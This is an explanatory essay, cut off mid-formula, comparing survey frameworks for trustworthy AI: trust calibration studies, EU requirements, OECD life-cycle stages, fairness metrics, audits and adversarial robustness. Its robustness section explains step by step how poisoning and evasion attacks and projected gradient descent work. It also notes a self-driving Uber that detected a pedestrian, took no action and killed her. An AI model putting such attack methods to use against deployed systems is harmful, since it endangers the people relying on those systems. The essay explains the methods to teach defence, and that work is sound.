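# Life-cycle frameworks for trustworthy AI: what the main surveys cover, how they differ and what they leave out

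## What do "trustworthy AI" and "AI life cycle" mean?

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence with properties that would justify relying on it, such as fairness, accountability and robustness. A robust system keeps working correctly under errors, attacks or unfamiliar inputs. "Trustworthy AI" is also the name of a field of research and policy. Most people in the field agree that developers have to attend to these properties at every step of the AI life cycle, which runs from the first plan for a system to its shutdown.

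In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) traces the idea to trustworthy computing, a research area that goes back to a 1999 report by the US National Academies and that Bill Gates made a priority at Microsoft in a January 2002 memo. After two decades of such work, "trustworthy" had come to mean that a computer system is reliable, safe, secure, private, usable and available when people need it. For AI, Wing adds accuracy on data the system has not met before, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and the ethical collection and use of data, and she leaves the list open. Some of these properties can conflict. A team may have to give up some accuracy to get a fairer model, and fairness itself has several reasonable mathematical definitions, some of which cannot be satisfied at the same time. Engineers therefore have no single score to maximize, which may be part of why the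 field has produced so many frameworks.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and the two don't necessarily match. Philosophers make the same distinction for relations between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains, and Duenser and Douglas (2023) apply it to AI in *Who to Trust, How and Why*. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) compares how trustworthy a system actually is (TW) with how trustworthy a given user believes it to be (B). Trust is appropriate when B = TW. The user over-trusts the system when B > TW and under-trusts it when B < TW. Both quantities only make sense relative to a task. For example, a patient may reasonably trust a medical advice system about a rash but not about a lease.

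*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how far over-trust can go. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem reliable, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, so these figures measure how doctors respond to what they believe is AI advice and do not predict results in any real clinic.

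Wrongly withheld trust is less noticeable. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, summarised in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but they relied little on AI advice overall and mostly kept to their own judgement. When the advice was right and their own answer was wrong, this caution led to an incorrect classification.

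A user's belief that a system is trustworthy can also be correct by accident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) therefore adds the causal condition that trust is warranted only if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. For example, a user who judges a system by how polished its interface looks will often be right, because projects with large budgets tend to have both good models and good interfaces. But this user would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even when nothing goes wrong.

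Some philosophers would object to calling AI "trustworthy" at all. On Annette Baier's influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, trust differs from mere reliance because trust can be betrayed. People rely on alarm clocks and feel disappointed when they break, but an alarm clock cannot betray anyone. By that standard, an AI system could be reliable but never trustworthy. Duenser and Douglas reply that the user relies on the product and trusts the people who supply it. That seems a fair answer. If part of what users trust is a company, then part of what makes AI trustworthy lies outside the software, and testing the model would not reveal it.

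The distinction also helps with reading the literature, because many authors blur it. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI that discuss trust. In 108 of them, trust came up in connection with transparency and explainability, often on the assumption that explanations build trust. They found mixed evidence for this. Explanations have made users more willing to trust AI in some cases, but transparency has had the opposite effect in others. A reader can therefore learn something about trustworthiness from a catalogue of explanation methods, but little about whether anybody will trust the result.

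### The European guidelines of 2019

Much of the field takes its list of properties from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

According to the expert group, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust throughout the system's life cycle. Robustness has a social as well as a technical side, since a system built with good intentions can still do harm. Each of the three components is necessary, but none is sufficient on its own. *Introduction to Special Issue on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Calegari, Giannotti and colleagues, 2024) states that if tensions arise between the components, society should "endeavour to align them", but it does not give a method for doing so.

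The components rest on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand what a system does and why. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) finds that guidelines and surveys use different wording but agree on these four. Such general principles give developers little to act on, so the expert group turned them into seven requirements.

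| Requirement | What the expert group asks for |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and can supervise the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliability, reproducible results and a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, plus control over the quality of data and over access to it |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanations suited to the person who receives them, and notice that one is dealing with an AI system |
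| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access regardless of disability, and a say for stakeholders |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all human beings, including future generations, and sustainability |
| Accountability | Clear responsibility, audits of algorithms, data and design, and redress for people whom the system harms |

The seven differ in kind. An engineer can measure a model's accuracy in an afternoon, but redress depends on whether someone in the organisation answers complaints. Kowald and colleagues similarly observe that technical requirements such as robustness may rely on established metrics, while assessing human-centred ones often takes ethical, legal and cultural judgement.

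To make the list usable, the expert group added a set of assessment questions, tested them with organisations from June to December 2019 and released a revised version in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). ALTAI is a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers; legally binding duties came later, through a separate process.

Researchers took up the guidelines quickly. Calegari and colleagues open their special issue with the three components. Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, adopt the expert group's definitions for their interviews with AI practitioners. Kowald and colleagues use six requirements instead of seven, and treat sustainability, safety and data governance as foundations for the rest. When two surveys both name fairness and transparency, it may be only because their authors read the same European document,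 so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### The life cycle and its stages

The usual reference for the AI life cycle is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The 2019 text divided the life cycle into four phases, the first of which combined three activities. In May 2024 the OECD replaced this with a single list of seven phases.

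| 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Design, data and models | Plan and design |
| | Collect and process data |
| | Build models or adapt existing ones to specific tasks |
| Verification and validation | Test, evaluate, verify and validate |
| Deployment | Make available for use or deploy |
| Operation and monitoring | Operate and monitor |
| (a remark on the decision to retire a system) | Retire or decommission |

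In a report for its ministers, the OECD (2024) described the flat list as clearer than the old one but substantively the same, and noted that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already used a version of it. This is mostly right, but the wording about adapting existing models is new. It matters because a company that adapts someone else's model never saw how the data behind it was collected. The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definitions of an AI system and the AI system life cycle in laws, frameworks or guidance.

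Both versions of the text describe the stages as often iterative and not necessarily sequential, and the decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is in operation. Kowald and colleagues use only three phases (design, development and deployment), while Baldassarre and colleagues fit eight AI activities into the six phases of ordinary software development. The number of stages matters little. Dividing the life cycle into stages is useful because a fault can arise in one stage and appear in another.

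Suppose a company trains a model to tell dangerous skin lesions from harmless ones in photographs (the figures here are invented). The company has 9,500 photographs of light skin and 500 of dark skin. It sets aside a random tenth for testing, so the test photographs have about the same mix. The model is right on 92% of the light-skin images and 60% of the dark-skin ones. Overall accuracy on the test is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 60% = 90.4%, and the model passes. A clinic then installs it in a city where 40% of patients have dark skin. Accuracy there is 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 60% = 79.2%, and patients with dark skin get a disproportionate share of the errors.

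The fault arose when the team collected its data, not at deployment. The overall accuracy figure did not show it because the test photographs came from the same collection. Computing accuracy separately for each group could have revealed the fault during testing, but a team does that only if someone thought of it while planning. The clinic's staff may be the first to notice the fault, but they cannot repair the model themselves because that requires gathering more photographs.

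Classical program verification tries to prove M ⊨ P, meaning that the program M satisfies the property P. For a machine-learned model, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D covers both the data at hand and the unseen data that the model will receive after release. In the example, the company had checked that accuracy was acceptable on the photographs it had, but only assumed that the clinic's patients would resemble them. Anyone who writes D into the statement has to spell out that assumption, though Wing concedes that this does not settle how to know whether a description of unseen data is correct.

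Such faults do reach the public. Baldassarre and colleagues mention an algorithm that guided care for tens of millions of people and was found, when already in wide use, to be biased against dark-skinned patients. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) argue that most governance models deal with one aspect, such as fairness, at one stage, such as design, whereas organisations need to govern a system over its whole life. Their framework lists the design of performance monitoring and the monitoring itself as separate tasks. A team that leaves the design work until the system is live may find that it has no record of normal performance.

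### Survey articles

A survey article, or review, sorts the published research on a topic and describes the state of the field, without reporting new experiments. Many researchers want to publish them. *ACM Computing Surveys*, a journal for review articles, received 106 submissions for the special issue that Calegari and colleagues edited, and accepted 29.

Reviews differ in how their authors choose what to read. In a narrative review, the authors choose the literature by their own judgement, which suits a broad or unsettled topic but means nobody else can repeat the selection. In a systematic review, they state a search protocol (the databases, search terms and rules for including or excluding papers) so that another team can repeat the search and check the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, with its mammogram study, is a narrative review, and the 2023 review of appropriate trust is systematic.

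Plenty of work falls in between, including the review by Kowald and colleagues, who call their method semi-structured. For each of their six requirements, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, screened the 100 abstracts it ranked most relevant, and used those as a starting point for further reading. They then followed references and searched Google Scholar to fill gaps. They ended with 183 papers, ranging from 20 for human agency to 47 for transparency. They did not aim to be complete, and they left out solutions that apply only to specific use cases or domains. That is sensible for an overview, but the absence of a topic from those 183 papers is poor evidence that nobody has worked on it. A topic's absence from a review that states no search is even weaker evidence.

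Comparisons of frameworks for trustworthy AI often cover three reviews. Kaur and colleagues (2022) organise theirs by requirement, such as fairness, explainability and accountability. It is known as the human-centred review of the three, although Kowald and colleagues group it with accounts that focus on technical requirements. Liu and colleagues (2022) take a computational view and collect the algorithms and measurements that put each requirement into practice. Li and colleagues (2023) follow an AI product through its life cycle and assign methods to the stages at which developers apply them.

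## What does the human-centred survey cover?

*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Kaur, Uslu and colleagues, 2022) is a 38-page review in *ACM Computing Surveys* of what a trustworthy system needs. It lists five requirements: fairness, explainability, accountability, reliability and acceptance. The survey is called human-centred mainly because Kaur and colleagues look for ways to reduce the risks of AI and raise its acceptance with the help of users and society.

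Three of the four authors had covered much of the same material in an earlier, shorter review, *Requirements for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Kaur, Uslu and Durresi, 2021). It lists eleven properties: accuracy and robustness, non-discrimination, explainability, transparency, accountability, integrity, reproducibility, privacy, security, regulations, and human agency and oversight. Acceptance is not on the list. The review sorts the properties under the four ethical principles of the European guidelines. The list mixes properties of a system, such as integrity, which means staying within set operational, ethical or technical limits, with regulations, which governments write and engineers cannot build into a model.

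Kinney, Anastasiadou and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation management in AI*, used the 2022 survey as a basis for interviewing future users of AI systems, and they mark which measures they took from it. They also argue that Kaur and colleagues neither explain how to put the principles into practice nor check them with the people concerned.

### Fairness

In the shorter review, a fair system treats all users equally and favours no section of society. Kaur and colleagues describe several sources of bias. The data may misrepresent the world. For example, ImageNet, a widely used image collection, does not fairly represent people from different parts of the world. Accurate data can also carry a stereotype. If most engineers in the records are men, a model may rate men as better suited to engineering. The algorithm can add bias while it maximises accuracy on the training data, and the people who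 collect the data, design the system or use it can add bias too.

The remedies for unfairness apply at different points. One method generates test cases to find combinations of attributes, such as gender and race, that change the decision about an individual. In another, a third party rates an AI service by feeding it biased and unbiased data. A subsampling technique selects fair and diverse training examples, and an open-source toolkit, AI Fairness 360, packages fairness measures for industry. People's main role here is to examine systems, for instance when a team from several disciplines vets an algorithm. The computational survey covers formal definitions of fairness much more fully.

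Some of these remedies do less than the list suggests. A hiring model that marks down career breaks may put women at a disadvantage, but changing only the gender field would not reveal this, because the model's answer would stay the same. Kaur and colleagues also list "radioactive data", a Facebook technique, as a way to detect bias. The technique marks data so that its owner can later tell whether a model was trained on it. That could help trace a bias to its source, but only after someone has found the bias.

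### Explainability

In the shorter review, explainability means that users should be able to predict what the system will do with a given input and know what could make it fail. This definition is unusually easy to test. A team could show people some decisions with explanations, ask them to predict the next decision and count how often they are right. Kaur and colleagues report no such counts for the methods they list.

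The survey distinguishes methods that build explanation into a system during development from post-hoc methods, which treat the finished model as a black box. A typical post-hoc method varies an input many times, records the model's outputs, fits a simple proxy model to them and highlights the parts of the input that most affected the result. Another generates counterfactuals, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been 3,000 euros higher". Some explanations cover a single decision and others the whole model. If a proxy fits badly, the user gets a clear but inaccurate explanation of the real model.

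An explanation that helps a developer may mean nothing to a user without technical training. Kaur and colleagues also see a conflict between explainability and safety, because a transparent model is easier for outsiders to attack. Explanations are difficult to judge by their effect on users, too. Kinney and colleagues describe a study by Shin, with 350 participants, in which explaining why a service recommended certain news articles generated trust in the system. A plausible explanation of a poor recommendation might have done the same.

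### Accountability

In the shorter review, Kaur and colleagues first define accountability as the model's ability to justify its decisions and take responsibility for them. A few pages later, they write that algorithms cannot take responsibility, so designers should do so through testing, auditing and oversight. The second version is better because someone harmed by a wrong decision needs a person or an organisation that can reverse it or pay compensation.

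Auditing is the main method. The shorter review describes SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), an internal audit framework in which experts examine every step of development to prevent harm before release. Kinney and colleagues give a longer list of audits, drawn from the 2022 survey and two other works. In a code audit, the auditor reads the program. In a scraping audit, the auditor sends the system automated queries and collects the results. In a sock puppet audit, invented users send the queries. In a collaborative audit, real users report what the system showed them.

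The last three can work without access to the code, which is useful because, as Kinney and colleagues note, trade secrecy may allow companies to withhold their algorithms. Collaborative audits are also among the clearest examples of ordinary users reducing risk. A few hundred volunteers might see an error that affects only certain people, which an auditor with one account may never see.

### Reliability, testing and standards

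In the shorter review, the closest equivalents to reliability are accuracy, robustness, reproducibility and security. Kaur and colleagues list two techniques from the 2010s for protecting a model from manipulated inputs. Feature squeezing simplifies inputs, which leaves an attacker less room for small malicious changes. Adversarial training adds manipulated examples to the training set. The review also covers machine unlearning, in which developers remove the effect of malicious training data from a system after an attack.

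The 2022 survey by Kaur and colleagues covers privacy, although its abstract does not name privacy among its five requirements. Kinney and colleagues cite the survey, together with another work, for methods such as masking, encryption and federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without gathering their data in one place. These methods protect users but give them little active role.

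Kaur and colleagues also review strategies for verification and validation. In software engineering, verification roughly means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Kinney and colleagues take five techniques from the survey: metamorphic testing, expert panels, benchmarking, field trials and simulated environments.

Metamorphic testing helps when nobody knows the right answer, which software testers call the oracle problem. The tester changes an input in a way that should not matter and checks whether the output stays the same. For example, a tester who doesn't know the diagnosis can still check that a program classifies a skin lesion the same way when the photograph is turned upside down. But a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer both times, so expert panels and field trials are still necessary. People outside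 the development team are also most likely to notice during these panels and trials that the specification itself was wrong.

The 2022 survey also covers standardisation efforts, though little had been done by then. In the shorter review, Kaur and colleagues call the lack of clear requirements and standards one of the main obstacles in the field. In *Trustworthy Acceptance*, Durresi, Kaur and colleagues (2021) complain that standardisation had not got beyond high-level principles.

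### Human involvement as a method

In the shorter review, Kaur and colleagues call human agency and oversight the most important property. They want people involved in planning, design, development and oversight, where they can set limits, flag errors, override decisions and give feedback. For systems in use, they take three forms of oversight from a 2020 European Commission white paper.

| When a person steps in | Example in the shorter review |
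|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | A doctor checks the recommendation of a medical system |
| After the decision takes effect | A loan officer reviews a rejected application and can reverse the result |
| While the system is running | A driver takes control of an autonomous vehicle when a sensor fails |

Kinney and colleagues report that the 2022 survey defines four levels of risk and bases the degree of human involvement on them. People are heavily involved in high-risk systems, while low-risk systems run on their own. Kinney and colleagues illustrate this with a shop's product recommendations, where a bad suggestion does little harm, and a system that recommends treatments for disease.

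The scale is hard to apply to decisions that are both dangerous and fast. Nobody can approve an emergency stop in advance, so for vehicles the shorter review relies on a driver who takes over. It also mentions the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber with a backup driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian after its software had detected her and taken no action.

Prior approval also has a weakness, because a doctor who defers to the system provides no real check. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the final say on every image, yet many went along with wrong advice. Human involvement reduces risk only if the person has the time, information and independence to disagree.

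The shorter review offers little evidence on this point. Kaur and colleagues report one figure, for an intrusion-detection system called AI², whose detection rate tripled when security analysts gave it feedback. They conclude that all the solutions they list show how combining people and machines improves accuracy and reduces harm. They cite eight works for those solutions, and at least one of them co-wrote six of the eight. These six cover topics such as fake accounts in social networks, crime hotspots and the management of food, energy and water. Researchers normally cite their own work, but eight publications, most with shared authors, cannot establish that human involvement helps in general.

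Ordinary users and communities have a smaller role than experts. The shorter review mentions that community knowledge can help find fake accounts and that involving communities in design can help address algorithmic harm. Responsible AI UK's later *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and calls for meaningful user participation throughout the life cycle.

To consult users before a system is built, Kinney and colleagues interviewed five physicians, five teachers and four students about hypothetical assistants for medicine and education. All three groups wanted to be able to contest the system's output and wanted people to monitor it regularly, especially at the beginning. Human agency and oversight accounted for 18.7% of the phrases the researchers coded from physicians, 15.2% of those from teachers and 11.7% of those from students. Fourteen people discussing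 imagined products cannot represent users in general, and the counts partly reflect what the interviewers asked. Still, the participants had demands that a developer could act on, such as knowing which specific source an answer comes from.

### Acceptance as a requirement

Acceptance is closer to trust than to trustworthiness because it describes how people respond to a system, whereas the other four requirements describe the system or the organisation behind it.

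The idea came from the group's work on managing food, energy and water. An algorithm may find the best way to divide a river's water among farms and towns, but the plan fails if the farmers ignore it. Uslu, Kaur and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Trustworthy Human–Machine framework for collective decision making in Food–Energy–Water management* that a community has to accept such solutions before anyone can realistically apply them. This is a good reason to explain a plan and negotiate over it, but acceptance doesn't show that the plan is sound.

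The group also tried to measure acceptance. Durresi and colleagues proposed a metric for decisions about food, energy and water that relies on human experts. A related dissertation, *Trustworthy AI: Ensuring Explainability & Acceptance*, introduces a metric with which experts in a field evaluate an AI system and applies it to medical diagnosis. It calculates the acceptance value from a distance, presumably the one between the system's output and the experts' own view. Such a score is useful where the experts are reliable, but it is also high when they and the system make the same mistake, and it falls when the system correctly identifies something they missed.

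Acceptance also depends on things unrelated to the system's quality. Kinney and colleagues use a standard theory of technology acceptance with four main factors: how useful people expect a product to be, how much effort they expect it to take, what others around them think, and whether conditions such as technical support are in place. A designer can directly influence only the first two, so Kinney and colleagues add usefulness and effort to the seven European requirements as separate items, under the heading of acceptance "beyond trustworthiness". This seems tidier than making acceptance part of trustworthiness.

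Kinney and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues in which participants used one of two versions of an AI scheduling assistant. The versions were equally accurate, but one raised more false alarms and the other missed more meetings. People accepted the version with more false alarms significantly more readily and also believed, wrongly, that it was more accurate. Their preference may still have been reasonable, since a missed meeting is usually worse than a needless alert. Acceptance can therefore reflect which errors matter to users as well as mistaken beliefs about how often errors occur.

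A little arithmetic shows why a high acceptance rate says so little. Let *p* be the share of a system's advice that is correct, *a* the share of correct advice that a user follows and *b* the share of wrong advice that the user follows. Then:

acceptance rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose the system's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases (the figures are invented). One doctor follows 76 of the 80 correct suggestions and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. A second doctor follows 64 of the correct ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Both accept the advice 80 times, but the second follows four times as many wrong suggestions. A third doctor who follows every suggestion has an acceptance rate of 100% and makes all 20 of the system's mistakes.

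Measuring whether reliance is warranted means estimating *a* and *b* separately, which requires knowing which advice was wrong. Researchers in the mammogram and dermatology studies could do this because they had the correct answers, but a hospital can't if it only logs how often its doctors click "accept". Later work on human-AI interaction aims for warranted reliance. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2024) makes appropriate trust the goal of design, which means that a successful design will sometimes lower acceptance.

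Two other papers make similar corrections. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* warns that a convincing demonstration can lead people to trust a system too much, and recommends that high-risk systems show their uncertainty along with their results. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* distinguishes trust from mere acceptance of an output because trust rests on evidence, stays open to revision, and comes with ways for users to contest and correct the system.

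*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* makes a related criticism of policy, that EU lawmakers conflate trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Acceptability is a judgement about which risks people should have to bear. It differs from acceptance, which is a fact about which risks they put up with, because people may put up with a risk they should not have to bear or refuse one they should.

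Acceptance may still belong on the list. People who refuse a system may have noticed a harm that no test covered, especially if they know their circumstances better than the developers do, so refusal is worth investigating. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because people also accept systems when they are busy or impressed, or have no alternative.

### Stages of the life cycle

Kaur and colleagues organise their material by requirement, so a team preparing data has to look under fairness, privacy and security to find what applies. Kinney and colleagues rearranged part of the material by the six phases of CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects. They credit some of the measures jointly to the 2022 survey and other works.

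| Phase | Measures credited to the 2022 survey |
|---|---|
| Business understanding and planning | More human oversight for systems with higher risk |
| Data understanding | A summary of the data's main features and how the team collected it |
| Data preparation | Masking, encryption, federated learning and other privacy methods |
| Modelling | Models that are easy to interpret, or proxy models that explain opaque ones |
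| Evaluation | Audits, expert panels, benchmarks, field trials and simulations |
| Deployment | Monitoring and re-evaluation, including checks for new bias |

The survey covers all six phases but seems strongest on evaluation. For deployment, Kinney and colleagues draw on it only for monitoring. They cite other works on user training and technical support, defences against attacks, and procedures that let people contest a decision. Kaur and colleagues may still cover these topics, since Kinney and colleagues may have preferred other sources. Without a way for people to complain, monitoring would miss faults that only the affected person can see.

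CRISP-DM ends with deployment, so the table has no row for retirement. In the shorter review, Kaur and colleagues want people to be able to stop a system that is no longer safe, but they do not discuss who should decide to retire one, what should happen to its data or how its users would manage without it. They also say little about adapting another organisation's model, a phase the OECD added to its list in 2024. Their closest discussion is of a data-protection pipeline for projects in which agencies develop an AI system together.

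## What does the computational survey cover?

*Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collects algorithms and measurements for six requirements, which it calls dimensions: safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and auditability, and environmental well-being. A preprint appeared in 2021 and the 59-page journal version in November 2022. For most of the six, the survey defines the problem, classifies the methods, describes a few of them and lists software tools.

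The computational survey defines trustworthy AI as systems that solve problems like a human and benefit people "with no threat or risk of harm". No real system meets that standard, since even a very good medical test sometimes misses a disease. The survey's table of thirteen properties, grouped by technical, user and social perspective, is more useful. Its six dimensions cover seven of these properties.

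| Perspective | Properties that the six dimensions cover | Properties they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Robustness, explainability | Accuracy |
| User | Safety, privacy | Availability, usability, autonomy |
| Social | Fairness, accountability, environmental friendliness | Compliance with the law, ethics |

The survey discusses accuracy throughout, usually as something a team has to give up to get something else. Liu and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean that people decide how much power to give a system and can take it back.

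### Safety and robustness

Liu and colleagues say a trustworthy system stays accurate under different circumstances, but nearly all the methods they review deal with deliberate attacks. An attacker can change a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, but the model labels it a gibbon. Researchers have also made a road-sign detector read 35 mph as 85 mph.

The survey classifies attacks by timing, knowledge and goal. An attacker can plant false examples in the training data (a poisoning attack) or alter the inputs to a finished model (an evasion attack). A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as another person's identity. In a non-targeted attack, any wrong answer will do.

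Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because a model adds up so many of them. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is between 0 and 1, and a very simple model multiplies each by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every number by 8/255, or about 0.03, in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. This may well change the model's answer, although few people would notice the change to the image.

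The main defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state its objective as follows:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ from the set S, which might contain every change that alters each pixel value by at most ε. E is the average over the data. The aim of training is to find the parameters that give the lowest average loss when the attacker picks the most damaging change in S for each image.

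Finding the very worst change is impractical for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of a training image.
2. Work out, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number a small step in that direction.
4. Pull back any number that is now more than ε from its original value.
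5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then adjust the model so that it does better on the altered image.

Liu and colleagues mention that adversarial training takes longer than standard training, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and tends to produce models that resist attacks on their training images better than attacks on new ones.

Accuracy under attack has improved a lot since the early work. In 2017, the best model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks. On unaltered images it reaches 93.6%, which is 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary model.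 Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models lose an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points of accuracy, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Most papers on robust models do not report this loss.

Larger models and more training data make vision models only somewhat more robust to attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models against attacks such as masks, corrupted images and changes of style. On average, ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%.

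A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified defences try to guarantee that no change to an input up to a given size will alter the model's answer. In randomised smoothing, for example, the system classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer, which requires much more computing. Liu and colleagues are less hopeful about programs that try to detect manipulated inputs, since other researchers have bypassed several of these programs.

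Even a certificate covers only the changes in S. The skin-lesion model described earlier failed on dark skin because of its training photographs, with no attack involved. Such a model could resist every change of 8/255 and still fail in the clinic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such distances do not capture all real-world noise.

### Non-discrimination and fairness

Liu and colleagues distinguish group fairness, which compares outcomes across groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people. Formally, if persons i and j are similar, then |f(i) − f(j)| < ε, where f is the model's prediction and ε is a small number. The main difficulty in applying this definition is deciding who counts as similar.

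*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives exact definitions of two group measures that the survey covers. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group.

- **Demographic parity:** Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The bank approves the same share of each group.
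- **Equalised odds:** Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0. Among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default.

Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalised odds that compares only the people who would repay. Liu and colleagues paraphrase equalised odds as an equal probability of a correct classification. This is too loose, because a model could be right about 80% of each group while all its errors in one group were rejections of people who would repay and all its errors in the other were approvals of people who wouldn't.

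Now suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B (all figures in this example are invented). The difference in approval rates is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Demographic parity requires a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, so the bank doesn't meet it. Hardt and colleagues also describe a more lenient test, based on the "80% rule" in the legal literature, which counts a ratio of 0.8 or less as a disparate impact. The bank fails this test too, because its ratio is 0.75.

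Whether the bank satisfies equalised odds depends on who would have repaid. It might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved among these | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Approved among these | 12 (30%) | 21 (30%) |
| Approved in total | 60 | 45 |

Here equalised odds hold exactly. They fail if 60 people in each group would repay and the bank approves all 60 of them in group A, only 45 of them in group B, and nobody who would default. The approval rates are still 60% and 45%, but applicants who would repay have a 100% chance of a loan in group A and a 75% chance in group B. A regulator who saw only the approval rates could not tell the two cases apart.

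Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A bank can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and approving people at random in the other. If repayment rates differ between the groups, even a perfect prediction of who will repay violates it. Equalised odds avoids both problems but requires data that a bank rarely has, because the bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

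The survey sorts remedies for bias by when they apply. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving more weight to examples from an under-represented group. In-processing changes the training process, often by adding a penalty for biased results. Post-processing adjusts the model's decisions without changing the model.

Hardt and colleagues propose a post-processing method. They first measure, for each group, the share of good applicants and the share of bad applicants that the model approves. They then work out which pairs of rates each group could reach if the bank changed some decisions at random, and choose the pair that both groups can reach at the lowest cost. If a model produces a score, the bank can use a different cut-off for each group. (Liu and colleagues also cite the work for using the same cut-off for every group, which is not the method it proposes.)

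If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection cost the second bank the same, the method's cheapest solution is to reject a quarter of the good applicants in group A at random. The bank then approves 45 of the 60 good applicants in each group and nobody who would default, so equalised odds hold, but nobody in group B is better off. Hardt and colleagues would reply that the bank now has a reason to collect better data about group B, since its poor predictions there lose it 15 good customers in group A. That could work over time, but it doesn't help the 15 people the bank turned away.

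Some of the survey's categories also contain moral judgements. Liu and colleagues call a bias acceptable if other factors explain it. Their example is a dataset on which models predict higher salaries for men, which they consider reasonable because the men work longer hours. But whether the difference in hours justifies the predictions can't be determined from the data alone. It depends on why the women work fewer paid hours and what the predictions are for.

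### Explainability

Liu and colleagues, like Kaur and colleagues, separate built-in explanations from post-hoc ones, and they warn that post-hoc explanations are often unreliable and can mislead. They also classify explanation methods by whether they work on any model or only one type, whether they explain one decision or the whole model, and whether they use the model's gradients or vary its inputs.

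One of its main examples is LIME, a version of the proxy method described earlier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a decision about an input x as:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

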